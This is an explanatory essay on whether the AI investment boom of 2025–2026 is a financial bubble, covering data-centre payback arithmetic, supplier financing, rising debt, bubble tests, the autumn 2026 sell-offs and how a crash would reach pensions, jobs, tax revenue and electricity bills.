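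### The argument for bubbles

William Janeway, an economist who spent decades as a venture investor, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that a bubble may be good for society if users gain more than investors lose. Nobody can know in advance which uses of a new technology will be profitable, so people have to try many and waste money on most of them. Investors who assessed each project carefully would fund too few. Speculators who expect to sell at a higher price care less about whether a project will ever make a profit, so they fund experiments that more careful investors would refuse.

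Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue in *Boom* (2024) that bubbles help companies coordinate their investments. A data centre is worth little without chips, electricity, software and customers, and each supplier would prefer to wait for the others. During a bubble, each expects the others to go ahead, so they all build at once.

Both arguments are about society as a whole, but the gains often go to people other than those who paid. Suppose a network costs $100 to build, and users get $200 of value from it but pay only $30.

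| | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Users | +$170 |
| Investors | −$70 |
| Society | +$100 |

An investor uses the network too, but she gets only a small part of the $170. Her loss is easier to defend if she is a venture capitalist who chose the risk than if she is a worker whose pension fund bought the shares. A government could have paid for the network with taxes and spread the cost more evenly, as the United States did with its interstate highways, but governments also build things nobody needs.

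Janeway qualifies his argument by saying that a bubble does the least harm when it stays in the share market and out of the credit system, and the most good when it leaves something productive behind. The AI boom met the first condition better in 2024 than it does now, because companies have since borrowed heavily. How well it meets the second depends on how long the equipment lasts.

### What a data centre has to earn

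If equipment costs C and lasts n years, and investors require a yearly return r, it must produce this much cash every year after running costs:

C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

To recover $100 of spending over five years with a 10% annual return, the owner needs about $26 a year after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs take up half of revenue, the owner needs about $53 of revenue a year.

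| Life of the asset | Cash needed each year | Revenue needed at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40 | $80 |
| 5 years | $26 | $53 |
| 20 years, a cautious figure for a fibre-optic cable | $12 | $23 |
| 50 years, less than many railway tunnels | $10 | $20 |

The life of the equipment matters more than the return investors want. If they accept 6% instead of 10%, the five-year figure falls only from $26 to $24. If they still want 10% but the chips last three years instead of five, it rises from $26 to $40.

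Large cloud companies have generally assumed in their accounts that servers last five or six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two or three years was more realistic, because each new generation of chips does so much more work for the same electricity. But CoreWeave, a cloud company specializing in AI, reported that year that it had re-rented a batch of older Nvidia chips at within 5% of the original price. Demand for computing exceeded supply in October 2026, and rental prices were rising, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Old chips keep earning money while computing is scarce, but customers will drop them first if it becomes plentiful.

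Chips and servers are also only part of the cost. If $60 of every $100 goes on equipment that lasts five years and $40 on buildings and power connections that last 20, the owner needs $21 of cash a year, or $41 of revenue. After a crash, the buildings and power lines would remain useful, as railway tunnels did, but most of the money would have gone on chips that a new owner might replace within a few years.

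Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion of AI capital spending in 2026. The revenue needed to repay that one year of spending is:

| Assumption | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| Everything lasts three years | $615 billion, for three years |
| Everything lasts five years | $404 billion, for five years |
| 60% lasts five years and 40% lasts 20 | $314 billion, falling after five years |

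OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $108 billion a year, which is about a quarter of the middle figure. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others also earn money from AI, but part of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding up all the companies' revenue would count some dollars twice. Companies also use many of their chips to train new models, and customers don't pay directly for training.

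The two companies' combined revenue grew about fivefold in the past year. Another year like that would more than close the gap, though the $404 billion covers only equipment bought in 2026. If companies spend the same amount every year, they will soon be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once and need about $2 trillion a year, roughly 6% of the American economy. Goldman Sachs expects yearly spending to double to $1.6 trillion by 2031.

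Two trillion dollars is not an absurd amount for a technology that can do a growing part of the world's office work, but it requires AI companies to keep growing very fast while their prices fall. OpenAI's sales stopped growing for two months this autumn, which matters far more to those who have paid for data centres than to ChatGPT users.

*The Wall Street Journal* calculated in September 2026 that AI investment had reached 3.6% of American national output, compared with 2.2% for the country's railways in the 1800s and 1.1% for its internet networks between 1996 and 2003. Britain spent a far larger share of its output on railways in 1847, about 7%.

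### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some of the money that AI companies spend on chips comes from the companies that sell them the chips. People call this circular financing. An agreement between OpenAI and the chipmaker AMD in October 2025 shows how it can work:

1. OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips over several years to use six gigawatts of electricity.
2. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns them in batches as it takes deliveries and as AMD's share price reaches set levels, the highest of which is $600.
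3. Investors expected large sales, and AMD's shares rose 24% that day to about $204.
4. OpenAI can sell the shares it earns and use the money to pay for the chips. At $600 a share, the full number would be worth $96 billion.

AMD's other shareholders will own a smaller part of the company as a result. They may still gain overall, because AMD gained a very large customer that had mostly bought from Nvidia. Accounting rules require AMD to deduct the value of the shares from the sales it reports.

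Several things can go wrong at once. If OpenAI's customers spend less than it hopes, OpenAI will need fewer chips. AMD's share price will then probably fall, so the shares that were supposed to help pay for the chips will lose value just when OpenAI needs the money.

Lucent, the telephone equipment maker, used loans instead of shares. In 1998 it agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecommunications company, largely to buy Lucent's equipment. Lucent recorded the sales at once, though it had supplied the money. By 2000 it had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to almost a quarter of its annual sales. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million.

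If OpenAI failed, AMD would lose future sales but would have no loan to write off. Nvidia, which has invested directly in OpenAI, could lose its stake, but it can afford to. It took in $81.6 billion in one quarter this year, according to Wang and Chen, and it funds such investments mainly from its profits. Today's suppliers are therefore much less likely than Lucent to come close to bankruptcy. Their shareholders can still lose a great deal if part of the demand for chips depends on the suppliers' own financial support for their customers.

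### The turn to debt

Until 2025 the largest technology companies paid for most of their data centres out of profits. In 2026 they borrowed much more, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold a bond due in 100 years. Other borrowers turned to private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks.

Some of the borrowing does not appear as debt in the technology companies' accounts. In October 2025 Meta and the private credit firm Blue Owl set up a separate company to build a data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the company and Meta owns 20%. The company borrowed about $27 billion from bond investors and will rent the data centre to Meta. Meta can leave after four years, but if it does, it may have to compensate the investors for any fall in the building's value. Meta therefore carries much of the risk of the loan, even though the new company is the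 legal borrower.

Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, made such arrangements central to his case for a bubble in an October 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, gives his estimate that leases and other hidden debts will add about $3 trillion to the cloud companies' obligations over the next decade. Sharma thinks AI is a real advance but that investors have paid too much, bought too much, built too much and borrowed too much. He expects rising interest rates in the bond market to end the boom. (He also attributes more than half of American corporate profits to the government's budget deficit, which would make current earnings a poor guide to what companies can earn without it.)

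Oracle, a software company that now builds data centres, is the most exposed of the large borrowers. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from it over about five years, or about $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's annual revenue at its current rate. Oracle has to build the data centres first, and it has borrowed at least $100 billion to do so. In September 2026 it tried to delay payments on one in New Mexico by telling the developer that events beyond its control had prevented it from meeting its obligations. Credit rating agencies lowered its rating during the year.

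Investors can insure against a company's failure to repay its bonds, and the price of this insurance shows how worried they are. On 8 October 2026 it cost a record $2.61 a year to insure $100 of Oracle's debt for five years. If investors would recover $40 of every $100 after a default, they would lose $60, so the price matches a yearly default risk of

$2.61 / $60 = 4.4%

or about 20% over five years. The real risk is probably lower, because sellers of insurance charge extra for uncertainty. Even so, this is a high price for a company of Oracle's size, and its shareholders rank behind its lenders.

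Borrowing also means more people can lose money. Insurers and pension funds buy many of the bonds, often because they want something safer than shares. By October 2026, nearly all officials at the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meeting were concerned about AI debt.

### Tests for an AI bubble

The simplest test compares prices with profits. The Shiller price-earnings ratio divides the price of the S&P 500 by its companies' average profits over the past ten years, after inflation. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* reports that the ratio passed 40 in November 2025, close to its record of 44.19 in December 1999. The ratio has been above 30 since December 2023, and large falls have often followed that level. Anyone who sold that month missed a rise of about 60% in the Nasdaq Composite by December 2026, even after this autumn's losses.

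Owen Lamont, an economist at the fund manager Acadian, looks for four signs of a bubble: high prices, a widespread belief that prices will keep rising, newcomers putting money in, and companies selling many new shares. Lamont answered "not yet" in January but saw all four by November, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble*. The sale of new shares is the most useful sign, because executives know their companies well and prefer to sell when the price is high. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $169 billion, more than the roughly $130 billion raised in all American IPOs in 1999 and 2000, although the earlier total was larger after adjusting for inflation.

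In *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, Grotteria and Othen (2026), of London Business School and the University of Cambridge, put the probability of an AI bubble at 97% in September 2026. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, they used a language model to search about 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist* and score the roughly 468,000 that discussed financial markets for signs of speculation. They then used statistical models to turn the scores into a probability. The method gives 94% for the period before the dot-com crash.

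There are good reasons not to take the 97% literally. Two other statistical methods in the same study gave about 40%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026), and neither figure is the chance of an imminent crash. Financial journalists also overstate the danger. Their articles implied on average a 20% chance of a major crash within six months of a reported bubble, while the true frequency was 5.7%. The economists try to allow for this by measuring whether the warnings are stronger than usual. But this still measures how journalists write during a bubble, and journalists in 2026 know about the dot-com crash, which may influence their coverage.

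In the theory that Wang and Chen set out, investors will knowingly pay more than fundamental value only if the excess grows fast enough to make up for the risk that it vanishes. If they require 10% a year and there is a one-in-five chance each year that the bubble bursts completely, it must grow in every year that it survives by

1.10 / 0.80 − 1 = 37.5%

Many statistical tests therefore look for prices that rise faster and faster. But fundamental value can also rise very quickly when a company grows as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue was twelve times higher this autumn than a year earlier. Wang and Chen accept that no single test is enough and propose combining several. From the evidence up to May 2026, they conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it, such as highly valued private laboratories, software firms with thin profits and speculative data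 centres. They think profits gave much stronger support to the valuations of the big chip and infrastructure companies. Within weeks, shares in the two South Korean memory-chip makers collapsed despite their large profits.

Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You (2019) found 40 cases since the 1920s in which the shares of an American industry at least doubled within two years. In 21 of them, the shares fell 40% or more within the next two years. In the others, prices often kept rising, so average returns after a boom were not reliably lower than usual. An investor who sells after every steep rise avoids many crashes but also misses large gains.

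Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), five economists at the European Central Bank, argue in *The AI boom*, a post on the bank's blog, that a correction is likely whether or not investors have been foolish. They compare two explanations for high prices, which Randall (2026) summarises in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* In the first, investors are overconfident, and prices fall when their mood changes. In the second, investors are rational and pay a high price for a small chance of enormous success. They can spread that risk by owning other assets while only a few companies depend on AI. As the whole economy comes to depend on it, they no longer can, so they demand a higher return, which lowers prices.

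If investors require a return of 9.5% a year instead of 9%, the young company in the earlier example, whose payments grow 8% a year, is worth $1 / (0.095 − 0.08) = $67 a share instead of $100. The price falls by a third even though the company does as well as everyone expected. This part of the argument is persuasive, but the theory predicts a fall whether or not there is a bubble, so it can't help anyone tell if there is one. The economists also don't say when the fall will happen.

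Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, looked for patterns in how scientists cited one another before the dot-com crash and checked whether those patterns had returned in the AI era. They had not, so the researchers concluded that AI was either a new kind of bubble or not a bubble. Their method had little chance of showing whether AI is a bubble, because it drew on only one past bubble.

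### The case against a bubble

The best evidence against an AI bubble is that the leading companies make large profits. Goldman Sachs calculated in October 2025 that shares in the seven biggest American technology companies typically cost about $27 for each dollar of expected yearly profit, roughly half as much as shares in the seven biggest companies of the late 1990s. Cisco's buyers had paid about $200 for each dollar it was then earning. The Irish Times' *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2026) argues that the boom may still end badly but is not a bubble, because a bubble requires some kind of irrationality, which is hard to find in AI shares.

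Demand is another important difference. After the dot-com crash, most fibre lay unused, but in 2026 companies have struggled to find enough computing power.

Both points are strong, but the boom itself produces part of the profits. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of chips that cost the chipmaker $30 to produce. The chipmaker records a $70 profit immediately, while the cloud company spreads its $100 cost over five years and deducts only $20 this year. Their combined profits rise by $50, although no AI customer has paid anything yet. The cloud company deducts the other $80 over the next four years, and if customers never pay enough to cover it, the resulting losses will cancel some or all of the early profits. Some demand for computing also comes from laboratories spending their investors' money, and it would shrink if those investors lost interest.

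The whole AI market therefore seems unlikely to be a bubble on the scale of 2000. Share prices are lower relative to profits than they were then, and people use what the companies have built. But shares in the companies that depend most on continued borrowing and very fast growth could still be worth much less than investors have paid.

### The sell-offs in China and the United States

Investors were extremely keen on Chinese technology shares before the country's STAR 50 index lost 40% between July and October 2026. When Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of AI chips, listed in December 2025, its shares closed the first day at more than five times the offer price. Journalists blamed the crash on limits on Chinese exports and weak demand at home. People around the world kept downloading Chinese AI models because they were useful, but the models were free, so the downloads did little for shareholders.

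American shares began to fall in October and dropped sharply after the midterm elections in early November. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). By 20 November the S&P 500 was also in a correction, which wiped out its gains for the year (Faridi, 2026, *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*).

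The indexes conceal much larger losses. Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compared how far seven technology companies had fallen from their highs by the end of 2000 and by late November 2026:

| Company | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | −60% | −64% |
| Oracle | −37% | −60% |
| Cisco | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | −54% | −42% |
| Seagate | −37% | −60% |
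| Nvidia | −62% | −48% |

The average fall is 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026. Mackintosh chose companies that existed in both years, most of which make hardware, so they don't represent the whole AI industry. The comparison also leaves out the many dot-com companies that disappeared. Still, someone who had put her savings into Nvidia or Oracle at the peak would have lost much more than the 12% that the S&P 500 lost.

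Prices partly recovered at the end of November, then fell again on 4 December after OpenAI's disappointing revenue figures. Anthropic's shares had closed well above their offer price the day before, so investors have not turned against every AI company.

Journalists and investors disagree about the cause:

- Stanciuc connects the November fall with voters' support for limits on data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*, reports that investors expected more regulation and more scrutiny from Congress.
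- Landymore emphasises doubts about profits. Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October, after its search advertising grew more slowly than investors had expected.
- Interest rates may have played a part. The Federal Reserve has suggested that it could raise them on 9 December, which would make borrowing for data centres more expensive.
- Investors who wanted Anthropic's new shares needed money for them, and some probably sold other technology shares to get it.

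The election explains the timing of the worst days in November, but not the crashes in South Korean shares in June and July, Chinese shares later in the summer, or Google in October. Doubts about whether AI spending will pay off fit all of these crashes better. They also fit the fact that shares of Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build for a single customer, fell more than most.

Nobody knows whether prices have reached their low. Mackintosh notes that the dot-com crash led to a recession, which brought another deep fall in 2001, and that nothing similar has happened yet. By the end of 2000 the Nasdaq Composite had lost half its value, and many investors thought it was cheap. Those who bought at that point had lost 55% by October 2002.

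## How a crash reaches people who never invested

Crypto tokens lost more than $1.8 trillion in value in 2022, and most people who owned none hardly noticed. Cornelli and colleagues looked for wider damage after the collapse of TerraUSD and the failure of FTX. They tested whether share prices fell more, and borrowing became harder, in countries where crypto apps were more popular. Over the seven days after each event, they found at best a weak link. They concluded that crypto was largely self-contained, but warned that the effect could have been much larger if crypto had been more closely tied to the rest of the economy.

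A week is too short to catch slower effects, such as the two bank closures that followed. In the last three months of 2022, crypto companies withdrew about two-thirds of their deposits from Silvergate, a Californian bank that specialised in serving them. In March 2023, less than three weeks after the BIS study came out, Silvergate announced that it would close. Days later, regulators shut Signature Bank, where about a fifth of deposits came from crypto customers. Rising interest rates and poor management also played a part in the closures. Depositors at both banks got their money back. Even with these failures included, the damage outside crypto was small for a loss of $1.8 trillion.

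A crash in AI shares would probably spread further, because far more savings, jobs and tax revenue depend on them.

### Index funds and pensions

Most index funds hold each company in proportion to its market value. If AI companies make up $20 of every $100 in an index, and their shares quadruple while all others stay the same, they then make up $80 of every $160. A saver who has done nothing now has half the money in her fund in AI, and half of every new contribution goes there too.

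The largest companies can drag down an index on a day when most shares rise. An hour before trading closed on 4 December 2026, Nvidia was down 8.1% and the S&P 500 was down 1.5%, even though more companies in the index had risen than fallen, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

In October 2025, JPMorgan counted 30 companies linked to AI and found they made up about 44% of the S&P 500. The proportion has changed since, and some of the companies also have plenty of other business. The table uses the 44% figure to show what three people, each with $100,000 in retirement savings, would lose if AI shares halved and everything else held steady. Two of them own target-date funds, which move money from shares into bonds as retirement approaches.

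| Savings | In large American companies | In AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in an S&P 500 fund | $100,000 | $44,000 | $22,000 |
| Target-date fund, 20 years before retirement | $48,000 | $21,100 | $10,600 |
| Target-date fund, in retirement | $18,000 | $7,900 | $4,000 |

The second fund holds 80% of its money in shares and the third holds 30%. Three-fifths of those shares are in the United States. Shares in foreign chipmakers would add to the losses. A typical saver in mid-career would lose about a tenth of her pension, which is painful but much less than an Enron employee lost.

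About four in ten American families own no shares, even through a pension, but they may still have to help cover losses in other people's pensions. When a traditional city or state pension fund loses money, the shortfall comes out of taxes or public services. In 2001, American state and local pension funds had roughly enough money to pay the benefits they had promised, but by 2004 they had less than 90% of what they needed.

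### Less spending by shareholders

People who feel poorer spend less. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, uses a standard estimate that households cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar they lose in shares. A family whose portfolio falls by $200,000 would spend about $4,000 less a year, perhaps on restaurant meals or a new kitchen. Waiters and carpenters would then lose income, even if they own no shares.

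For a $10 trillion fall in share prices, the same estimate gives

$10 trillion × 0.02 = $200 billion

or about 0.6% of the American economy. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), published a much gloomier estimate in October 2025. She calculated that a crash as severe as the dot-com one would cost American households more than $20 trillion and take about two percentage points off economic growth. She assumed both a larger loss and a stronger response to it, of nearly four cents per dollar. JPMorgan's economists also used almost four cents when they estimated how much AI shares had raised spending during the boom, so two cents may be too low.

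### Cuts in business investment

The dot-com crash hurt the economy mainly by reducing business investment. American business investment fell by about 9% after inflation over 2001 and 2002, while consumers kept spending more each year. The recession lasted from March to November 2001 and was very mild, with total output falling by less than 1%.

The job market took much longer to recover. Employers cut about 2.7 million jobs, or 2% of the total, between early 2001 and August 2003, and employment did not return to its earlier peak until 2005. Unemployment rose from 4.3% at the start of the recession to 6.3% in June 2003.

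Slok (2026) argues in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* that the collapse in telecommunications spending tipped the economy into recession. Most economists would agree that falling investment was the main cause, but the Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates in 1999 and 2000, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made things worse. The job losses are harder to attribute, and no accepted estimate separates their causes. About a third of them were in the three industries at the centre of the boom, where some manufacturing was moving abroad anyway. But the crash also cost jobs in advertising, consulting and other businesses that had sold to technology companies.

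How much a similar fall in AI investment would matter depends on how large that investment is. The 3.6% of American output that *The Wall Street Journal* reported is a projection. It comes from Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, where it is the average yearly investment needed between 2025 and 2032 if companies complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by the end of that period and continue work on others. In Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, the projection was 2.8%. The figure for the internet build-out also varies, from 0.8% in that draft to 1.1% in the newspaper. Measured spending gives a less dramatic comparison:

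| Investment | Share of American output |
|---|---|
| AI data centres, early 2026 | 0.8% |
| All computing infrastructure, early 2026 | 1.5% |
| Largest cloud companies, 2025 | 1.4% |
| Telecommunications at its peak, 2000 | 1.2% |
| Housing at its peak, 2005 | 6.6% |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI, a research group, and the others from Slok. Epoch AI counted only American spending, and only the part of computer purchases above the pre-2023 trend, so its 0.8% is a conservative estimate. The cloud companies' figure probably overstates AI's share, because it includes data centres abroad and other kinds of computing. AI investment in early 2026 was therefore about as large as the telecommunications boom, and it has grown quickly since. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies should exceed $800 billion this year, up from just over $400 billion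 in 2025. If companies carry out their plans, AI investment will be much larger than the telecommunications boom was at its peak.

Economists disagree about how much the United States economy already depends on AI investment. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh attributes essentially all American growth in the last quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure, and he told Columbia Business School that the country would basically be in recession without data centres. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, put AI's contribution to growth in 2025 at "basically zero".

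Imports are the main reason for the gap. Suppose a company spends $100 on servers, and $80 of that pays for parts from Taiwan and South Korea. Statisticians add $100 of investment to American output and subtract $80 of imports, so output rises by only $20. Epoch AI found that the growth in American computer spending closely tracked imports of AI chips. If companies stopped buying servers, Asian factory workers would lose more income than Americans would.

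Other kinds of investment might also recover after a crash. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* reports that investment in data centres tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, but total productive investment did not grow relative to the economy because companies spent less on other things. If AI has been taking electricians and loans away from other projects, some of those projects could then go ahead.

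### Lenders and insurers

As Liberty Street Economics (2026) notes, conditions in credit markets hardly affected the large AI companies while they paid for data centres out of profits. Now that they borrow heavily, a crash would also hurt the insurers and pension funds that lend to them.

Van Nieuwerburgh explains why the debt is riskier than it appears from the technology companies' accounts. The companies tend to buy the chips with their own money, while outside lenders typically finance 70% to 80% of the cost of the buildings and power connections. Suppose a developer builds a $100 million data centre with a $75 million loan, and the tenant later leaves. If the building is then worth only $60 million, the developer loses the $25 million it invested and the lenders lose $15 million.

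An insurer that loses money on such loans still owes its customers their retirement income. If it fails, state guarantee schemes in the United States usually protect up to $250,000 for each customer, and other insurers pay the cost. More often, lenders that have lost money become more cautious, so a business unrelated to AI, such as a bakery that needs a new oven, might not be able to get a loan.

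Few banks got into serious trouble after the dot-com crash. Fifteen American banks failed in 2001 and 2002 together, compared with 140 in 2009 alone, after the housing crash. Most of the losses in 2000 were on shares, and people whose shares fall in value have no debt to repay unless they borrowed to buy them.

### Lower tax revenue

Governments tax the profits people make on shares, so tax revenue falls after a crash. The US federal government collected about $127 billion in tax on capital gains made in 2000, but only about $49 billion on those made in 2002.

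The dot-com crash hit California especially hard. The state's income tax revenue from capital gains and stock options fell by about two-thirds within two years, from roughly $17 billion. California raised university fees and, for a few weeks, tripled a tax on car owners, so students and drivers who had never bought a share paid for part of the shortfall. In November 2025 the state's budget analysts warned that its revenue again depended on investors' enthusiasm, this time for AI shares.

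### What officials have warned about

Central banks and international bodies have warned about AI several times since the autumn of 2025. One of these bodies is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system for the world's largest economies.

| Institution | Date | What it feared |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | October and December 2025 | A sharp fall in AI shares, then losses on loans to AI companies |
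| IMF | October 2025 | Weaker world growth, with developing countries suffering most |
| Financial Stability Board | May 2026 | Large losses at private credit funds, and a rush by investors to withdraw |
| Federal Reserve officials | August to October 2026 | Rising AI debt in complex and opaque structures |
| IMF | October 2026 | A fall in AI-related assets, made worse by borrowing and by investments concentrated in a few companies |

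As the companies borrowed more, warnings began to focus on their debt rather than their share prices. Jeff Schmid, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, also asked whether AI was becoming "too big to fail". If it were, a government might feel forced to rescue AI companies with public money, and taxpayers who had never shared in the gains would bear some of the losses.

None of these warnings included a date. On 4 December 2026 the Nasdaq Composite was still about 5% higher than on the day of the Bank of England's first warning. Part of these institutions' job is to describe what could go wrong, so a warning doesn't mean they expect a crash.

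### Reasons to expect less damage

The largest AI investors are very profitable and could cut their spending without going bankrupt, unlike Global Crossing or Winstar. Banks hold much more capital than they did before the 2008 crisis. Many private credit funds also limit how quickly investors can withdraw, which gives the funds time to avoid rushed sales of loans at low prices.

Bivens finds that a $10 trillion loss in AI shares would be about half as large, relative to the economy, as the losses of 2006 to 2009. About half of the earlier loss was in housing, and people cut their spending two or three times as much for each dollar they lose on a house as for each dollar they lose on shares. He also thought that AI's financing was much less fragile than that of the housing boom. That is probably still true, but it becomes less so as companies borrow more to build data centres.

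High inflation would make it harder for the Federal Reserve to rescue the economy than it was in 2001. The Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year, which helped to keep the recession short. In December 2026, investors expect it to raise rates.

The fall in November has done little visible harm so far. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the people with the most money in shares told the University of Michigan's November survey that their finances had worsened. SpaceX had to offer lenders 8.3% a year to borrow $32 billion. But *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 rose from 6,918 on 20 November to 7,404 on 1 December and that factories were still expanding. Employers had 7.7 million open jobs in October, the most since May 2024.

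The Associated Press reports that American employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000. The loss could be an early sign of trouble, but falling share prices are unlikely to explain much of it. The government counts jobs around the middle of the month, before the worst days of the sell-off, and companies usually take months to respond to lower share prices.

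AI's usefulness makes a complete collapse less likely, since customers would still pay for the services after a crash. But it also means a crash would hurt more people who never invested than crypto's did. Companies expected many customers, so they built data centres, hired construction workers and borrowed from insurers. Crypto attracted tens of millions of buyers, but few employers, lenders or governments came to depend on it. A 30% fall in AI shares would therefore do far more harm to non-investors than a 70% fall in bitcoin would.

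### Electricity bills and tax breaks

Some people pay for the AI boom even if it never crashes. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that one 200-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 170,000 American households. At that rate, the 183 gigawatts of data centres he projects would use as much as 156 million households, more than the United States has.

The best evidence that data centres raise household bills comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States. PJM pays power stations to be available when demand is highest, at a price set by auction. That price rose about ninefold in the auction for the year beginning in June 2025, and PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's cost to data centres. That is about $140 for each person, though businesses pay part of it.

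In a 2025 study, however, Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest.

Both results make sense if the effect depends on spare capacity. Suppose a grid costs $100 a year to run and sells 100 units of electricity, so each unit costs $1. A data centre then buys another 25 units:

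| Cost of serving the data centre | New price per unit |
|---|---|
| $10, because the grid has spare capacity | $110 / 125 = $0.88 |
| $50, because it needs new power stations and lines | $150 / 125 = $1.20 |

Data centres probably kept electricity bills down in many places while the grid had spare capacity, but they are more likely to raise bills as that capacity runs out.

Bitcoin mining has had similar effects on a smaller scale. The US government estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity in 2023, compared with about 4.4% for all other data centres. Plattsburgh, a small city in New York State, had a fixed quota of cheap hydroelectric power, and in the winter of 2017–18 miners used so much of it that the city had to buy expensive power elsewhere. Some residents' monthly bills rose by $100 or more, and the city banned new mines for 18 months. Miners can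 switch off their machines when electricity is scarce, whereas AI data centres run almost continuously.

Many states also give data centres tax breaks. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up $928 million of sales tax in the 2023 financial year and recovered about half of it through other taxes, according to its legislature's auditors. Local governments can do much better. In Loudoun County, data centres provide almost a third of local revenue, so the county can tax homeowners less. Van Nieuwerburgh cites research showing that subsidies influence where companies build, but a state that attracts a data centre from its neighbour creates no new jobs for the country as a whole.

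A crash would increase these costs. A utility builds power lines that last for decades, and if the data centre they serve closes after five years, other customers may have to pay the remaining cost. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators tried to prevent this by making new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. The rule protects households only if the company that signed the contract can still pay.
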